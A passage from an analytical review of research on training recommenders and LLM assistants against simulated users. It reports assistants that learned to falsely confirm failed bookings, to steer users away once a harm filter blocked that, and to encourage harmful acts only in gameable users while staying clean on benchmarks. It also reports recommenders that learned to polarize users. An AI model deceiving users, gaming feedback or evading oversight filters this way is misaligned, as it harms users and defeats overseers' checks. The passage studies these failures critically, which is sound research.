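| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Each time a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, the simulator multiplies that user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor p, which averages more than 1. The probability cannot rise above 0.75. The same rule applies in reverse to right-wing users, and centrists never change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization, and they call their version greatly simplified. The effect does not wear off during the 30 articles, and users never leave, however much unwelcome content they receive.

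The recommender learned by Q-learning, which uses experience to estimate the long-run reward of each action in each state. It had data only on how many articles from each source the user had received and clicked on. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges to the best policy. Companies would more plausibly use the neural-network version, but that version lacks this guarantee and might have converged to a harmless policy even if a manipulative one produced more reward.

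The trained policy treated left-wing users in three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly offered centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter, it mainly offered right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half, it offered left-wing articles, which the users now clicked on more often. Right-wing users got the same pattern with left and right swapped, and centrists mostly received centrist articles. The same phases appeared when Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the policy on four kinds of user not included in its training.

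They infer tampering from what this policy recommends and do not report retraining the agent on users with fixed interests. The inference is still convincing, because showing right-wing articles to left-wing users makes sense only if it raises later rewards. The centrists are also a partial control, since the rule exempts them and the policy did not give them polarizing recommendations.

A comparison with a simple baseline is harder to interpret. The baseline recommended its first ten articles at random, then recommended only from the source with the most clicks per article. It collected about as much reward as the trained policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that learning tends toward the unsafe policy even when other policies get about as much reward. But ten random articles include about three from the opposing side on average, so the baseline also polarizes users, by accident. Its reward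 therefore does not show how much a policy that left users unchanged would collect.

A simple calculation shows how much the assumed rule matters for a strong-left user whose leaning the policy already knows. Thirty left-wing articles get 12 clicks on average if the user's preferences never change. Replacing the first one with a right-wing article loses 0.3 of a click on average, but multiplies the chance of a click on each of the other 29 by p. This gains 29 × 0.4 × (p − 1) clicks, so the replacement increases total clicks if p averages more than about 1.026.

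With 300 articles instead of 30, polarization is profitable if the average p is above about 1.0025. Because the rule makes the effect permanent, polarization is profitable for almost any degree of malleability if the session is long enough. The assumption that the effect lasts therefore matters at least as much as the effect's initial size.

### Moving users to where they are easier to please

Carroll and colleagues asked whether a developer could anticipate such shifts before deployment and train a recommender to avoid them. Their 2022 experiment uses an abstract space of tastes. Preferences and items are directions on a circle, and the value of an item x to a user with preference u is the cosine of the angle between them, written x·u. This is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for an opposite. The recommender chooses a feed, which is a mixture of item types, and the user selects one item from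 it with probability

P(x) ∝ s(x) · exp(β x·u)

Here s(x) is the share of the feed made up of item type x, and β now measures how consistently users choose what suits them. At β = 0 they would ignore their preferences and choose at random from the feed.

Carroll and colleagues made β depend on the user's preference. β has a local peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. If the feed contains every direction equally, the formula gives an average engagement of about 0.45 for a user at 80° and about 0.86 for one at 270°. Moving a user from 80° to 270° therefore nearly doubles engagement with the same feed. All users started near 130°, much closer to the lower peak.

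The rule for preference change adapts an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. After each feed, the simulated user expects later feeds to contain mostly what was common in this one. The expected share of an item type is proportional to the cube of its present share, so a type that was twice as common as another is expected to be eight times as common. The user then moves to a new preference u′, and is more likely to choose one with a high value of

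V(u′) = E[λ x·u + (1 − λ) x·u′]

where x is an item that the user expects to consume, u is the current preference and λ is 0.9. The formula trades off engagement under the current preference against engagement under the new one. Carroll and colleagues describe the result as a move toward more "convenient" preferences. If a user expects a feed full of one kind of item, it is convenient to start liking that kind.

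Together, these rules make 80° and 270° attractor points, where preferences tend to gather. With a random recommender, most users drifted toward 80°. A policy trained by reinforcement learning with a long horizon drove them to around 270° instead. A myopic policy had the same effect, but much more weakly.

To judge these shifts, Carroll and colleagues score each chosen item in three ways. Its value under the user's current preferences is ordinary engagement. They also compute its value under the preferences that the user had at the start, and under "natural" preferences, those that the user would have developed with a random recommender. The penalized policies train on the sum of all three, with equal weights, so they lose reward if users end up choosing things that their initial or natural selves would not have valued. In the following results, training and scoring both used the true rules:

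| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon policy scored higher on engagement than the myopic one, 7.49 to 5.71. But the items it chose scored a total of −0.08 when judged by users' initial preferences, against 1.99 for the myopic policy. A developer who looked only at engagement would pick the policy that scores worst on both other measures.

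With the penalty, the long-horizon policy's summed score rose from 6.33 to 16.05 and its engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%, which would matter to a company that depends on engagement, and it leaves engagement lower than under the unpenalized myopic policy. The rise in the summed score is also weaker evidence of benefit to users than it seems, because the penalized policy was trained to increase that score. The rise shows that training met its objective, but whether users are better off depends on whether initial and natural preferences are the right standards.

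Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that both standards are rough. The natural standard, unlike the initial one, allows some change in preferences. But it is based on a random feed, which still influences users and in this experiment led most of them toward 80°. Ideally, natural preferences would be those of a person who could examine all available content without a recommender selecting it. Nobody can observe such a person, so the random feed is used as an approximation.

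### Learning the rule from logs

A real company would not know how its users' preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn this from records. They generated 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each from the hand-written users, trained a network on 7,500 of them and kept the rest for testing. They gave the network the formula for P(x), and it had to infer the users' preferences from only their feeds and choices. Moderate errors in the formula did little harm to its predictions, but larger ones made the results worse.

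The team then trained new recommenders inside this learned simulator and tested them on the original hand-written users, who played the part of real people. For the unpenalized policy, the learned simulator's estimates compare with the true scores as follows:

| Score | Estimated | True |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 6.49 | 6.40 |
| Initial preferences | −0.80 | −1.24 |
| Natural preferences | 1.48 | −1.83 |
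| Sum | 7.17 | 3.36 |

The estimate of engagement was almost exactly right, so the policy did not earn its reward by exploiting errors in the simulator. But the estimated sum was more than twice the true value, and the natural-preference score accounts for nearly 90% of the difference. The simulator predicted that this score would be positive, when users' natural selves would have given the items a negative total.

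This error likely arose because the prediction was difficult. Optimization does not explain it, because the unpenalized policy was not rewarded for a high natural-preference score. The network had to predict what a user would have become under another recommender, after this one had already changed the user. In separate tests, it predicted such alternative histories somewhat less well than ordinary ones. A simulator can therefore forecast engagement well and still badly underestimate the accompanying harm.

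For the penalized policy, the estimated sum was 15.15 and the true sum was 15.52. The learned simulator thus ranked the two policies correctly, which Carroll and colleagues consider the important result. But the true scores differ by 12 points, and an error of nearly 4 points could reverse the ranking of policies with closer scores.

The logs were also unusually helpful. Half came from a policy that chose among many different feeds at random. The other half came from one that usually showed an even mixture of everything, as the random recommender did. Carroll and colleagues expect real logs to cover many different policies too, but most of those policies would have chosen content to please users, so their logs would provide less evidence about what happens when a policy doesn't do this.

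### Other rules of change

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may not have this property. The position of the higher peak is part of that setup. If users had been most consistent at 80° instead of 270°, the system would have gained most by moving them to the preferences they were already drifting toward. The same algorithm, with the same incentive, would then probably have scored well on natural preferences.

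Designers can choose rules with more support from experimental psychology, but psychologists have documented several effects that imply different rules. In mere exposure, people come to like something more just from encountering it. In operant conditioning, preferences shift toward things that turned out better than expected. In hedonic adaptation, satisfaction returns to its usual level some time after a change.

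The strong-left user from the political simulation shows how much the choice matters. Suppose again that the policy knows the user's leaning and has 30 articles to offer. Let each change multiply the chance of a click on left-wing articles by exactly 1.1, up to the limit of 0.75. A direct calculation gives the best policy under four rules:

| Assumed rule | Best policy | Expected clicks | Final chance of a left-wing click |
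|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes the user | Left-wing articles throughout | 12 | 0.40 |
| Each right-wing article raises the chance | Seven right-wing articles, then left-wing | About 18 | 0.75 |
| Each left-wing article raises the chance | Left-wing articles throughout | About 21 | 0.75 |
| Each right-wing article raises the chance, but every left-wing article halves the accumulated increase | Left-wing articles throughout | 12 | 0.40 |

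Deliberate polarization appears only under the second rule, which resembles that of Kasirzadeh and Evans. In the last row, the effect exists but fades, as in hedonic adaptation, and the policy gets the most clicks by not exploiting it. Showing seven right-wing articles at the start would reduce the total to about 10.6 clicks.

The third rule, a form of mere exposure, is the most troubling for attempts to detect manipulation. The user ends up exactly as polarized as under the second rule, but the best policy is the same as if the user never changed. This policy does not exploit user tampering as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it, because their definition compares policies, and here the policy that is best for an unchanging user also causes the change. Carroll and colleagues' penalties would not alter the policy either, because this user likes left-wing articles best under their current preferences,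 their initial preferences, and the preferences a random feed would produce.

### Sufficiency and prevalence

In these experiments, the researchers decided in advance how the simulated users would change. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that right-wing articles polarize left-wing readers, and Carroll and colleagues assumed that people become more predictable when their tastes change. No amount of training could have contradicted these assumptions.

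The policies themselves were learned in training. The political recommender learned only from clicks, with no instructions to profile its users first, treat left and right symmetrically, or leave centrists alone. One can fairly object that basic Q-learning, which provably finds the best policy, was bound to find this one, and that a few lines of arithmetic predict much of it. The objection applies less to the neural-network policy of Carroll and colleagues, which had no such guarantee. The slow effects in the chocolate-and-kale environment also show that an algorithm can miss a strategy that would increase its reward.

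The best defense of these studies is that they show that if users respond in a certain way, an ordinary algorithm trained only to maximize clicks can learn a multi-step strategy for changing their preferences, even if nobody intended it to. One simulation is enough to support this claim, because the claim is only that this can happen.

Showing that a mechanism is sufficient does not show how often it operates among real users. Repeating the political simulation a million times would make the estimate of the policy's reward more precise, but it would not show how real readers respond to opposing views. A simulation in which no manipulation emerged would not be reassuring either, since its designers might have assumed users who are too hard to influence or whose preference changes fade too quickly. Kasirzadeh and Evans accept this limit, writing that their experiment contributes less to understanding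 how tampering would appear in a real setting. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

Simulation can still help estimate prevalence by identifying what to measure. In the political example, the important quantities are how much one opposing article changes later clicks, how long the change lasts, and how many unwelcome articles people tolerate before they leave. An average increase in later clicks of 1% per article would not make polarization worthwhile over 30 articles, but it would over 300 if the increase were permanent. A field study that measured only the immediate effect could not distinguish between these cases.

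## Assistants trained for the approval of simulated users

In the recommender simulations, a policy earned extra clicks by first changing what users wanted. An assistant can often get a good rating immediately by giving users the answer they are hoping for. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on such ratings, with another language model playing the users. This training produced the false flight confirmation discussed earlier, among other behaviors.

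Developers usually pay people to judge an assistant's replies, but they have good reasons to train on ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead. These ratings are free and can help an assistant adapt to each person, and satisfied users are good for business. The experiment tests what else an assistant might learn from the ratings.

### Four settings

In the therapy-talk setting, users tell a therapy chatbot about a problem they are tempted to give in to, such as gambling, smoking or violent anger. In the booking setting, users ask for a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket, but the assistant's booking tool always fails, and the users can't see that it failed. In the advice setting, users are unsure whether to do something risky, such as gambling or skipping their medication, and those who go ahead have a good experience. In the political setting, liberal, conservative,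 socialist and alt-right users ask charged questions.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for these settings. In therapy talk, each one includes notes on the user's age, job, history and character, much like those kept by a commercial chatbot's memory feature. The assistant replies once in therapy talk and political questions, and twice in the other settings.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, wrote the users' later messages and rated the assistant's replies from the user's point of view. In the advice setting, the team used GPT-4o-mini as the rater because Llama was not realistic enough. The assistant in the main experiments also started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so in most settings the assistant and the simulated user were built from the same model.

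The instructions to the rating model determined what the simulated users would approve of:

| Setting | The user, as described to the rating model | Behavior after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants the chatbot to affirm the harmful choice | Encouragement, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Dislikes errors and long replies | False confirmations, or talking the user out of booking |
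| Harmful-action advice | Is emotional, rates by feeling, hates refusals | Leaving out the risks |
| Political questions | Prefers replies that match their ideology | Agreement with even extreme views |

### From ratings to training

The training method is an iterated form of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies labeled good or bad. Other common methods need a choice between two replies to the same message, which chatbot users seldom provide.

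Each round begins with new conversations between the current assistant and the simulated users. The rating model assigns a probability P(k) to each whole number k from 1 to 10, and the reward for a reply is the average

r = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + … + 10·P(10)

A conversation with two replies receives the mean of their rewards. The top sixteenth of conversations by reward count as thumbs-up, the bottom sixteenth count as thumbs-down, and the rest are not used, so a batch of 160 yields ten of each. KTO then makes the assistant's replies in the top group more likely and those in the bottom group less likely, and the updated assistant starts the next round. Training stops when the ratings level off. The team evaluated the version with the highest ratings, since a developer would probably choose that one.

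These labels are relative. A safety-trained model rarely encourages anyone to gamble, so in the first round even the ten best-rated replies may be harmless, but they will tend to be the ones closest to what the user wanted to hear. The next round starts from a slightly more permissive assistant and again rewards its most permissive replies. This probably helps explain why harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and kept getting more extreme, which surprised Williams and colleagues because their method finds new strategies only by sampling replies at random.

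### What the assistants learned

Before training, the assistant behaved well almost everywhere. The main exceptions were political questions, where it already tended to agree with users, and some conversations about harmful actions. After training, problematic behavior was more common in all four settings. GPT-4o-mini scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for harm or deception, and the team counted the conversations that scored in the upper half. In the advice setting, they instead counted how often the simulated user took the harmful action.

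In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and gave advice on avoiding notice. In the advice setting, a transplant patient wondered whether to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, and the assistant suggested trusting their gut.

The booking assistant learned three ways to avoid the low ratings that followed an admitted error. It falsely claimed success, cast doubt on whether the user should book at all, or carried on as if nothing had happened, such as by asking for more details. The rating instructions described a user who dislikes errors but mentioned none of these behaviors.

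The learned behaviors also carried over to topics the team had held out of training, and an assistant trained only on harmful-action advice made false claims about bookings. These results make it less likely that each assistant had merely learned phrases that scored well with one rating prompt.

The team repeated the experiments with Google's Gemma-2 models, at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and problematic behavior again increased significantly. They regard these results as lower bounds because they spent less effort tuning the runs. A simpler training method, which only imitates the best-rated conversations, led to similar behavior more slowly and less reliably. The effect is therefore not limited to Llama or KTO, although even the largest of these models is much smaller than a leading commercial assistant.

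### Targeting 2% of users

In the experiments described so far, every simulated user was gameable. Williams and colleagues consider this especially unrealistic for therapy conversations, since many real clients would rate an uncomfortable truth above encouragement to relapse, so they mixed gameable clients with ones who were not. Among clients with a spending problem, the rating model's instructions described the gameable ones as wanting the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend and the others as wanting to be talked out of it.

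Even when only 2% of clients were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in those clients while giving the rest appropriate advice. In one example, two nearly identical profiles describe Mateo, a chef who shouts at his staff and his wife and asks for help. The chatbot praised his honesty and proposed looking into the causes of his anger when his character traits suggested independence, but told him to assert his dominance when they suggested gullibility.

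Those traits made targeting easy. When Claude wrote the profiles, it was instructed to imply that gameable clients were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and that the others could make their own decisions. The conference version, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, is more cautious about this result than the original and adds that whether targeting is worthwhile will depend partly on how easy gameable users are to identify.

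Four further checks removed the description of users as gullible. In the one that most resembles a controlled experiment, the profiles differed only in favorite color. Gameable clients liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to treat them differently, faster than it had with the original traits. Williams and colleagues suggest that a safety-trained model may be extra careful with someone described as gullible, which would slow the discovery of harmful replies. The check shows that the cue need not relate to vulnerability, though it does need to be reliable, and in this check color perfectly predicted which clients were gameable.

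Two of the checks dropped the notes and left only the client's opening message. If the message made the difference between gameable clients and the others fairly clear, the chatbot again learned quickly. If the difference was subtle, it struggled when conversations had one reply but had no trouble when they had two. Even the subtle messages contain hints, though. In the printed examples, the gameable clients ask the chatbot for its opinion or reassurance, while the others mostly describe their situation.

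In the hardest check, gameable clients and other clients began with identical text, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded. After training, 75% of its conversations with gameable clients were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other clients.

All four checks used populations in which half of the clients were gameable. If a successful manipulation gains as much reward as a mistaken one loses, manipulating 75% of gameable clients and 20% of the others yields a net gain in such a population. If only 2% of clients were gameable, the same rates would lose about 13 times as much reward as they gained. Williams and colleagues expect the rates to change with the share of gameable users. A chatbot trained with few of them might learn to wait for stronger evidence, or might not learn to manipulate at all. The checks show that targeting can work without an explicit label,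 and the 2% run shows that it can work when gameable users are rare. Neither shows that it works when gameable users are both rare and hard to recognize, which is probably the usual situation outside a simulation.

### Safety data and a judge that filters

To reduce harmful behavior, the team mixed safety examples into every round of training. The examples came from two public collections, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which record which of two replies people preferred. Harmful behavior fell only a little, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. The examples presumably taught the model how to respond to ordinary requests, while the ratings still rewarded it for treating the particular users in the simulation differently.

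The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini filter out conversations in which it classified the assistant's behavior as harmful, so that they could not serve as positive examples. The team tried a plain question about harm, a long list of principles, and a harm scale from 1 to 5 with a cutoff at 2. Another variant used the rejected conversations as negative examples instead of removing them. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no variant was consistently the best, and using the scale together with negative examples did not provide the benefits of both.

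Booking was the most instructive failure. The filter had access to the failed tool call, and its instructions defined hiding an error from the user as deception. It stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking. One user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but worried that reading subtitles might be tiring. After training with the filter, the assistant agreed that it could be, and suggested trying a shorter film before buying a pass. This advice looks considerate on its own, but it means the user may never find out that the booking system was down.

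The filter failed for a different reason in therapy talk and political questions. It detected harmful replies well there, and the conversations it let through were mostly harmless. The assistant still learned to produce harmful replies, apparently by extrapolating from the borderline ones. Relative labels help explain this, because once the worst conversations are removed, the most permissive of the rest have the highest ratings. In these two settings, using the same judge to screen the finished assistant's replies would probably protect users better than using it to screen the training data.

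### Benchmarks that barely changed

The team also tested the trained models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. One asks quiz questions and measures how the accuracy of the answers changes when the user suggests an answer. Another asks for feedback on an argument, a poem or a piece of mathematics, and measures whether the feedback changes when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The toxicity benchmark has the model complete a sentence 25 times and records how often at least one completion is toxic. Williams and colleagues report these scores, where higher is worse:

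| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with HH-RLHF safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Harmful-action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

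When all therapy clients were gameable, benchmark scores for sycophancy in answers and for toxicity both rose by half, which a developer who looked closely might have noticed. But the booking assistant's scores did not change, and the chatbot that targeted 2% of its clients scored slightly better than the original model. Quiz questions and unfinished sentences don't involve a failed booking or a gullible client, so they don't trigger the learned behavior. Williams and colleagues compare this behavior to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a certain trigger, although nobody planted it in this case.

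Adding safety data made the benchmarks more misleading. The chatbot trained with it scored far better than the original model on all three benchmarks but still encouraged harmful behavior in therapy conversations. A developer relying on these benchmarks would have concluded that the safety data had worked. Testing on conversations like those in training would be more informative, but usually only the developer has them. The judge model also often missed the subtler manipulation in the booking and advice settings.

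A model's written reasoning may not reveal the problem. Williams and colleagues gave a therapy chatbot, trained with 10% gameable clients, a private scratchpad and asked it to keep questioning its own goals before replying. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the client. In an extreme test, 19 of 20 replies recommended methamphetamine even though, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the client would die if he took it. Training had never involved a scratchpad, so it had affected the reasoning without rewarding it directly. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL stands for reinforcement learning). They also warn that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. The very forceful scratchpad instructions may also have influenced what the model wrote.

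### What the prompts had already settled

In therapy talk and political questions, the designers largely determined which direction the assistant's behavior would shift. A rating model told that the user wants encouragement to overspend will reward that encouragement, which is no more surprising than polarization in a simulation where readers are programmed to be polarized by opposing articles. The designers did not specify how quickly the assistant would abandon its safety training, how far it would go, or that it would learn to treat different users differently.

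The advice setting makes a stranger assumption, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic, that users who take the harmful action enjoy it and give higher ratings later as a result. Whether a user acts is also simulated. GPT-4o-mini estimates the likelihood on a scale from 1 to 5, and the program then makes a random draw based on that estimate. A rise in the share of users who act therefore means that the assistant became more persuasive by GPT-4o-mini's estimate.

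The booking task assumes much less about users. Real customers also dislike errors and can't see a tool call fail, so the assumed weakness is probably real, at least for ratings that people give before they expect a ticket. Other parts of the setup favor deception. The tool fails every time, whereas on a working service failures would be a small part of the training data. The assistant is also told in its instructions that users will not know about an error unless it mentions one. But the same instructions forbid giving ticket details that did not come from a successful search, and the trained assistant gave them anyway.

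The authors reply that they wanted to show what can emerge in plausible settings, not how often it happens. They argue that this only requires a small minority of real users to give the kind of feedback they simulated, and they offer several reasons to expect such a minority. People like to have their views confirmed, they rate a reply before its consequences are known, and they often can't see what the assistant did. A few may reward harmful replies on purpose, to teach the system bad behavior.

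This is a good reply to the objection that most people are not like the simulated clients. It is a weaker reply to the objection about cues, because a minority is enough only if the assistant can identify its members, and the 2% run made that easy. It also does not settle whether the minority's ratings would be as consistent as those of a model following instructions. A real client with a gambling problem might welcome encouragement one day and resent it the next, which would make the pattern harder to learn.

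Williams and colleagues did not test their assistants on people, citing the cost of repeated deployment and the ethics of exposing people to such advice. They point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback produced models that misled human evaluators.

They also distinguish the feedback gaming they found from feedback tampering, in which a system changes people's preferences or values more deeply and lastingly. In most of their settings the simulated users' standards stay the same, so the assistant exploits a weakness that is already there. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about preference shift, which the recommender simulations studied. Training with horizons of up to ten steps, which might have revealed slower forms of influence, was so unstable that harmful behavior was not significantly greater than with one or two steps. The team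 attributes this to a weak training method. Another possible reason is that a single reply can already get a high rating in these settings, so influencing users over more steps would add little.

### Simulated customers, voters and readers

A later experiment comes closer to separating the effect of training from the effect of the prompts, because its simulated users were not told to reward anything harmful. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two newer but still small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The models' instructions required each text to stay faithful to a real product description, biography or article.

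GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 personas from a collection of character profiles, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each persona read two competing texts, wrote down its thoughts, and chose the product it would buy, the candidate it would vote for or the post it would like.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, the model trains only on the text the majority preferred and the reasoning that preceded it. Their own method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what all 20 personas thought of the two texts. The idea is that the personas' comments may show which part of a pitch was convincing, which their choice alone does not.

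Both methods generally made the models slightly more competitive. A trained model that had not improved would win half of its contests against the original. The trained models exceeded that by 2.4 to 4.9 percentage points in elections and by 2.4 to 7.5 on social media. In sales, Llama gained about 6 points and Qwen almost nothing.

GPT-4o then checked 1,024 texts from each model for five kinds of problem. The table gives the percentage of texts that it flagged:

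| Problem | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
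| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The rate rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter with text feedback. El and Zou describe the pattern as a bargain in which models gain competitive success but lose alignment.

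Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose 57% with rejection fine-tuning, but only from about 9 flagged pitches in 1,024 to about 15. The published error margins come from running the check three times, so they reflect inconsistency in GPT-4o's judgments, not variation between training runs. Only the rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is clearly larger than chance would produce, by a rough calculation that treats the texts as independent. The evidence for the other increases is mainly how consistently the rates rose.

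The increase in problems was less consistent when El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the country. The gains in competitiveness were similar or larger on average. When each training method is counted separately, the rate of problems rose in 13 of 20 comparisons with these demographic personas, against 18 of 20 with the character profiles. Misrepresentation and populism increased with both audiences, but with the demographic one, election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The task and the models were the same, so changing the description of the simulated users was enough to remove some of the harms.

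The checks are narrow. A text counts as disinformation if it includes any number missing from the source, so the check would flag correct figures from the model's general knowledge and miss false statements without numbers. A text counts as populist if it uses charged phrases such as "take back". People who reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts mostly agreed with them, although GPT-4o missed a number of cases of unsafe encouragement.

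The figures also don't show that models must do harm to win. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, while Llama's posts won more likes and contained less disinformation. The paper's abstract obscures this by pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from a different training run. The sales gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%.

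The simulated customers chose between two pitches without seeing the product description, which may have encouraged fabrication. An invented detail could make a pitch more attractive and never count against it. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the description did not mention the material. A real customer might check the listing or return the product. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications, which might reduce the problem.

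They did test the Llama sales model on people. After attention checks, 38 participants compared pitches for 49 products and chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to its 55.9% with simulated customers. The reported significance is somewhat too strong because it treats 925 answers from 38 people as independent, but the improvement in persuasiveness does seem to have transferred. They did not ask participants whether the pitches were accurate. GPT-4o had flagged only 2.60% of this model's pitches for misrepresentation, against 2.28% before training, so nearly all of its wins must have come from pitches that were not flagged.

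## How simulated users of assistants differ from real ones

Several teams have measured how closely simulated users resemble real ones by comparing people's and simulators' conversations about the same tasks, without training an assistant.

### Customers who make the task easier

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with people. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an air purifier. Three people attempted each task. The team then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer, keeping the same customer-service agent (GPT-5.2) and the same automatic check of the company's database.

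The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. With most of the general-purpose models it did better, reaching 77.8% with the easiest customers. Zhou and colleagues compared the customers' behavior on four dimensions, and found differences on all of them:

| Dimension | Example | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
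| | Messages with a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information | Order numbers, emails and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8b) |
| Clarification | Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Reaction to errors | Messages that change the request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

In the air purifier task, the agent asked for a name and ZIP code. The human customer typed only those, then had to try again with a user ID, and took eight messages to finish. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it had forgotten the order number, and finished in three messages.

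Zhou and colleagues conclude that such customers put the agent in an "easy mode". This is plausible, but they did not vary one behavior at a time, so the comparison doesn't show which difference raised the success rate. Volunteering details can't be enough on its own, because UserLM-8b, the simulator that Naous and colleagues trained on WildChat, gave nearly twice as many details per message as people did, yet the agent succeeded less often with it than with people. The same was true of the other three models trained specifically to imitate users or human-like behavior. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the models' trouble following complex instructions, so a low success rate doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic.

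The fourth dimension is the least certain because the team counted emotional words, accusations and changes of approach in all messages, without checking whether the agent had just made an error.

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person can make it less like one overall. The team told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration, and tested it on 50 tasks. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. Its score on an overall index of similarity to people, from 0 to 100, fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The best of the 31 simulators scored 76.0, and separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

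The index weights six components equally, and one of them includes how often users type dashes. Like the television static in the theoretical example, dashes may not matter for training. A developer would learn more from the separate measures, which Zhou and colleagues also recommend reporting.

The human data has weaknesses too. Participants were paid to play a role, and they may have been more patient than real customers seeking a refund. The team also kept only conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role properly. This filter may have removed some of the least cooperative people. If so, the real gap is larger than the measured one.

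### Satisfied users and completed tasks

In some training methods, the simulated user also rates the assistant. To compare such ratings with human ones, Zhou and colleagues had participants fill in a survey after each conversation and had language models rate the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than the participants did on a three-level scale, and rated willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-level scale.

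A constant bias of this kind would do little harm in training, because it would raise the scores of good and bad replies equally and leave their order unchanged. A simulator does harm when it overrates bad replies more than good ones, and average differences can't show whether it does.

GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than the participants in judging whether the agent had completed the task. The participants were much more lenient than the database check, judging 70.6% of the conversations that failed it to be successful.

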